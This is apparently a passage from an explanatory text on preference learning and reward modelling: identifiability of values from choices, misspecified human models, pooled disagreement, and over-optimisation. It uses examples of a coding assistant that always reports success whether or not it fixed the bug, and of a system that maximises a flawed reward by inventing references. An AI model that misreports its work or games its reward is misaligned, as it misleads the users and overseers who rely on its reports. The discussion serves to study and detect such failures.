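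Some of the measurements fit this explanation. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models began to learn after about 2,000 comparisons, whether they had millions or billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the StackExchange votes and then on about 7,000 human-labelled pairs, and it scored 86.6% on a test with misleading answers. Without the votes, the model scored only 83.4%, even when trained on 800,000 pairs from another dataset. But the votes amounted to 15 million comparisons, so this kind of pretraining reduces the need for expensive labels by using far more cheap ones.

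The agreement between the theory and the datasets may still be accidental, because the predicted range is so wide that the datasets could easily fall within it by chance. The theory doesn't determine the 10% target, and with targets from 5% to 20% the two formulas give anything from about 20,000 to 1.6 million comparisons. Developers also usually train the whole network, while the linear theory covers only training the last layer. If all eight billion parameters counted separately, d/ε would be 80 billion at the 10% target.

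Dataset sizes also depend on how much data developers can get. Wang and colleagues used 15 million pairs because that was about as many as they could collect from StackExchange, and Liu and colleagues gathered whatever public data the licences allowed. Neither dataset's size is an estimate of how many comparisons a reward model needs.

The slope would be a better test than the total, but measuring it requires data of the same kind at every size. Without the StackExchange votes, Wang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model predicted Arena users' preferences with 63.3% accuracy after 7,000 pairs from one dataset, 63.2% after 100,000 pairs from another, and 66.2% after 800,000 pairs from a third. The datasets differed in who made the comparisons and what they compared, as well as in size, so these results can't confirm or refute either formula.

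## Recognising errors that more data cannot remove

A learning curve can fall to zero error while the model is still wrong about what people want, because the curve measures how well the model predicts choices, and quite different values can lead to the same choices. Other errors remain because the data combine choices from people who disagree, leave out part of the outcome or come from the wrong situations. Collecting more of the same data only makes the observer more confident in the mistaken conclusion.

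### Tastes and mistakes that lead to the same purchases

Suppose the coffee drinker switches to tea when coffee costs more than 2.2 times as much per ounce as tea. She may value an ounce of coffee as much as 2.2 ounces of tea, or she may value it as much as only 1.8 ounces but choose as if it were worth 0.4 more because of the coffee display by the till. Both explanations predict the same purchase at every set of prices, so no number of purchases can show which is right.

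Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Every reward function then fits her behaviour, given a suitable planner. For the coffee drinker, these accounts all fit:

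| What she wants | How she turns it into purchases |
|---|---|
| Coffee, at 1.8 ounces of tea per ounce | Well, except that the display adds 0.4 |
| Nothing, because all bundles are equally good to her | She follows a fixed routine |
| To make exactly the purchases she makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the purchases she makes | She always does the worst thing |
| The reverse of the first row | She mistakes bad bundles for good ones, then chooses as in the first row |

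This matters to anyone who acts on the estimate. Suppose an assistant must hand her coffee or tea but can't rule out that her tastes are the reverse of what they seem. The right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the assistant hands over coffee with probability *q*, its expected loss is 2(1 − *q*) if she wants coffee and 2*q* if she wants tea. The larger of these is always at least 1, which is half the worst possible loss of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same factor of one half.

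Choosing the simplest account that fits, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward function and the planner. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. The three middle rows of the table need only that information and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. The last row needs only the first row's program and an instruction to reverse both parts. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either.

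They also argue that the true account is much longer than the minimum, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account needs a number for each such effect. The claim about length is a conjecture, and it matters because if the true account were instead the shortest by just ten bits, a learner that halves an account's probability for each extra bit would favour it over any rival by about 1,000 to one. Even without this conjecture, a learner can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish a person's tastes from their reverse, since nothing ensures that the true version is the shorter of the two.

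### A consistent chooser who picks what she likes least

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who has a clear idea of what would make her happy but always picks the option that makes her least happy, perhaps because she follows a bad rule of thumb. Her choices are consistent, so a single ranking fits all of them, but that ranking is the reverse of her own.

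Shopping data can expose such a person if she has to spend her whole budget. Suppose the coffee drinker values an ounce of coffee at 2.2 ounces of tea and minimises her utility. On the first day, coffee and tea both cost $2 an ounce, and she spends her $12 on six ounces of tea. On the second day, coffee costs $6 an ounce and tea still costs $2, and she spends her $12 on two ounces of coffee. The two purchases violate GARP because she could have bought the coffee for $4 on the first day and could have afforded the tea on the second.

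The test works here only because the observer assumes, rather than infers from the data, that people like more of each good. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and suggest that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Chatbot answers don't differ in a quantity that everyone wants more of, so developers can check annotators' choices by including pairs with an agreed best answer, such as a correct and an incorrect sum. Repeatedly choosing the incorrect sum is a warning sign, but these checks detect only the kinds of mistake they test for.

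Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider it unrealistic to model an irrational person as a utility minimiser. They seem right about people, but even a rare case would show that consistency is weak evidence of good choices, and milder cases are easy to find.

Rubinstein and Salant give an example of an error that more data cannot remove. Someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer who records only the candidates and the choice concludes that he prefers candidate A. They recommend recording more about each choice, such as the order of the options. Shuffling the files would then show that he always takes the top one.

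Moving the coffee display is a similar experiment. If the shopper then switches at a price ratio of 1.8, the display accounts for the other 0.4. The observer still has to judge whether the display distracts her or reminds her how much she likes coffee.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Observing her reasoning would show which explanation is right, if the observer knows what each step refers to.

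### A slightly wrong model of how people choose

In practice, observers assume a model of people's errors, and that model may be wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) studies what happens when it is. In one example, a person in a grid of squares looks at most four steps ahead, so she heads for a nearby reward and never considers a better one further away. An observer who assumes that she plans fully but makes random errors concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the further one. In the study's simulations, using the wrong model made the observer's estimates of people's values far worse than the biases themselves did. When the observer knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes improved the estimates.

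Some mistakes in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ones, assuming unlimited data. Most of their results concern the exponential model of noisy choice from the courier example:

| What the observer gets wrong | What remains reliable |
|---|---|
| The amount of noise | The ranking of all policies |
| The form of the noise, if every action is possible and the best ones are the most common | The best policy |
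| The discount factor, or where actions lead | Neither |
| Anything, if the observer assumes perfect choices | Neither |

Misjudging the amount of noise is harmless because it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An error in the discount factor is more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

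The argument compares two routes to the same place, one direct and one with a stop. Suppose a student can start a job now, which is worth 5 to her, or take a course first, which adds nothing. Her discount factor is 0.94, but the observer assumes 0.95. Her choices show only that starting now is better by 5. Under the observer's assumption, a reward of 950 for enrolling and −1,000 for the next step fits these choices equally well, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. At her actual discount factor, however, those rewards make the course worth 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10, so an adviser who used them would send her on the course.

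A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the invented rewards are larger. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. At 0.5, the rankings are roughly unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same is true of errors about where actions lead.

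These are worst cases. The rewards invented for the student are hundreds of times larger than the real stakes, and a learner that prefers small rewards would have chosen zero instead. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function is still among them.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that when actions can vary continuously, for any dataset there can be a person whose behaviour is very close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Such a case is unlikely in practice, because their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset.

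Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each choice curves downwards by at least *c* as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model).

The KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose that, at the person's true utilities, the model predicts a 60% chance of a choice that she makes half the time. The divergence is then 0.020. For Bradley–Terry probabilities between 40% and 60%, *c* is 0.24, so the error in the utility gap can be at most about 0.41. The actual error is also 0.41, the utility gap that corresponds to a 60% preference in the Bradley–Terry model. The model's mistake is modest here and so is the resulting error in the utilities, but even unlimited data would not remove that error.

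Hong and colleagues also found in experiments, including one with human players of a lunar-landing game, that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. However, they assume that one reward function fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real problems.

An analyst can check whether a model is wrong by simulating choices from it and comparing them with the real ones. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that detected differences for the standard models. But a model with the wrong discount factor can fit the choices perfectly, as it did for the student, so the analyst should also repeat the estimate with several plausible discount factors. If the recommended action changes, it depends on the assumed discount factor, and measuring that factor separately would be more useful than collecting more demonstrations.

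Learning the biases from the same data is harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts. Researchers have built particular biases into their models, such as a tendency to discount the near future too steeply. An attempt to learn the biases and the rewards in two separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

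### One reward model for people who disagree

Reward models usually pool comparisons from many people. Suppose 60% of them value output A at 1 unit more than B, and 40% value B at 4 units more than A. If everyone's units are comparable, B is better by 1 unit on average. The pooled result depends on how reliably people choose. In the table, the chance that someone picks A follows the Bradley–Terry model, with her utility gap multiplied by a sensitivity β:

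| Sensitivity β | The 60% group picks A | The 40% group picks A | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 12% | 42% |
| 1.6 | 83% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | almost never | 57% |
| No errors | 100% | never | 60% |

More careful annotators would make the pooled answer worse. The pooled data correctly favour B when people often make errors, but wrongly favour A when people choose carefully, because nearly certain choices don't show how much better one option is than the other.

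The choice of pairs to compare can also change the learned ranking. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reports a finding by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda scores. An output's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose nobody makes errors, 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B comes first. If the developers draw C less than half as often as A or B, A comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

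A ranking that changes with the mix of pairs is therefore a sign of this problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that it could affect Arena's chatbot leaderboard, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

They measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone has the same sensitivity β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

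(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

That is 2.5 for β = 5, where people pick a perfect output over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. The proven guarantee is weaker for ordinary RLHF with no limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point. Its distortion is at most the square of this number, which is 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, it can be at least about β.

The proof of the lower limit uses a minority with strong tastes. For β = 5, suppose 19.9% of people value output A at 1 and every other output at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other output at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each other output, but every pair of outputs splits the votes 50–50, so no method can find A except by luck.

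### What several answers from one person add

Gölz and colleagues note that a method could find A from the correlations between one person's answers. In this example, two answers per person are not quite enough. Suppose that each person compares A with two other outputs and that her errors are independent. A wins both comparisons 31% of the time, compared with 25% if the answers were coin tosses, which shows that people disagree about A. But A would also win both 31% of the time if 19.9% of people hated it and everyone else slightly preferred it, and A would then be the worst choice.

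A third answer from the same person makes it possible to tell the two cases apart, because A wins all three comparisons 24% of the time if the minority loves it and 19% if the minority hates it. Developers can use this information only if they record which answers came from the same person.

They also need a method that uses the information. Gölz and colleagues adjust the example so that A narrowly loses to every other output. However many comparisons each person makes, the same limit on distortion then applies to any method that picks such an output no more often than uniform random choice would. Ordinary RLHF is one of these methods.

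Nash learning from human feedback is another, but it achieves the best guarantee possible under that limit. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time, without fitting a reward. Its guarantee holds for every distribution of pairs, including when developers restrict how far the language model may move from its starting point.

Ordinary RLHF can do much worse under such a limit. Let β be 10, and suppose nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. If almost every comparison involves C, the fitted rewards of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C slightly more often because of the few people who value it. A language model that can't move far enough to produce C, but can choose freely between A and B, will then produce B, even though A's average utility is 500 times higher.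 The example is extreme, because C has to appear about 20,000 times as often as A or B, but the error arises from an ordinary gap in the data, since people rarely compared the two outputs that the model had to choose between.

High average utility can still leave some groups badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers distortion group by group.

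### Choosing without seeing the whole outcome

People can also share clear preferences but judge outputs from incomplete information. Suppose two coding assistants try to fix a bug, and annotators see only the final message. Assistant A succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise reports that it failed. Assistant B succeeds 50% of the time and always reports success. The annotators prefer a report of success to a report of failure, and choose at random if both report success.

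When annotators can't see whether the bug was really fixed, B wins 65% of the comparisons. If they could see this, A would win 60%. Collecting a million comparisons would only make the estimate of B's false advantage more precise.

A quick check is to show annotators a random sample of the same pairs with the complete record. In this example, A's share would rise from 35% to 60%, a change large enough to detect with 100 comparisons. The best remedy is to give annotators the missing information from the start, for instance by running the code and showing them the test results.

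That isn't always possible, because some consequences appear only months later. An observer can then try to model what annotators believe about the things they can't see. An annotator who knows that B always reports success will discount its reports, and her choices will be more informative. But the observer has to know her beliefs to infer her values. The same difficulty arises with the doctor, who may overestimate the risk of a heart attack or be especially afraid of missing one. If two outcomes always look identical to everyone, no comparison between them can show which one people would prefer.

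### Options that a person cannot rank

A utility function ranks every pair of options, but a person may be unable to rank a safer answer against a more useful one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to a learner, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The learner treats these reversals as noise around a ranking that doesn't exist.

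A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from difficulty comparing the options. Suppose a person picks a safe answer over a useful one half the time. A minor error in the safe answer is then fixed, and she prefers the corrected version to the original 95% of the time. If she was indifferent between the original answers, she should also pick the corrected answer over the useful one about 95% of the time. If she still picks each of them half the time, no utilities in a Bradley–Terry model fit her choices.

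With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts that the corrected answer beats the original 79% of the time and beats the useful answer 66% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, even with unlimited data.

Drago and colleagues let people answer that one option is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. An answer of "incomparable" may only mean that the question was unclear, but it may also reflect a conflict between objectives. They focus on the second case and give each option a separate utility for each objective, so that one option is clearly better only if it is better on all of them.

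The richer model has drawbacks. With two or more objectives, fitting any model that meets the paper's basic requirements is a non-convex problem, so the fitting method can get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best fit. The paper's error bound includes a term for this that doesn't shrink as the data grow. The developers also have to know the number of objectives in advance. The model usually identifies a set of reasonable options instead of a single best one, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give safety.

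Other preferences take shape only when someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values. They also mention an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Choosing whether to count the answer from before or after the argument is itself a value judgement.

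A randomised experiment can detect such effects. Suppose a binary search starts at a price ratio of 1 for a random half of a group of shoppers and at 8 for the other half, and the average estimates of *a* are 2.0 and 2.6 respectively. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it. An accurate report would give the whole range, because these shoppers may have no settled preference at price ratios between 2.0 and 2.6.

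### Low average error and a very bad choice

A system that optimises a learned reward leaves the distribution that a PAC guarantee covers, because it searches for the highest-scoring outputs even outside that distribution.

Suppose a language model invents a reference in one answer out of 10,000. A reward model correctly scores ordinary answers at 1, but it gives an answer with an invented reference +10 when its true value is −10. A system that maximises the reward model's score would therefore invent a reference every time. Yet the reward model's average error on the original answers is only 0.002, and a test set of 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of containing no invented references.

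This result occurs when the system can produce the bad output, the data rarely include it, and the reward model greatly overrates it. If every output had a probability of at least *p* in the data, an average error of ε would limit the error on any single output to ε/p, and the loss from choosing the highest-scoring output to 2ε/p. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require an average error of at most 0.000005. A language model can produce so many different outputs that *p* is close to zero, so even a very small average error puts almost no limit on the loss.

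Limiting how far the optimised system may move from the original one, as measured by KL divergence, has these effects in this example:

| Limit on KL divergence | Answers with an invented reference | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change allowed) | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.7 |
| None | 100% | −10 |

A strict limit prevents most of the damage, but in realistic cases it also prevents some of the gains from training. It gives little protection against an output just because the original model rarely produced it. If that model invented a reference only once in 100 million answers, the average error would be 0.0000002, but a limit of 1 would still let the share of answers with invented references rise to 7%.

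Skalse and Abate's (2024) distance between reward functions gives a better guarantee than average error. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, because the distance accounts for every possible step, not just those common in the data. But developers can't calculate this distance without knowing the true reward.

One observable sign of error is a score that keeps rising while people stop preferring the new outputs, as in the measurements of over-optimisation. A system could also track how uncertain its scores are and leave doubtful decisions to people. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can act or defer to a human with limited rationality. They prove that the assistant will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

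The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements on the optimised system's answers. Once 16% of them contain an invented reference, a fresh sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one such answer. An error that was nearly undetectable in the original data is then easy to find, provided that the people checking the answers can tell an invented reference from a real one.
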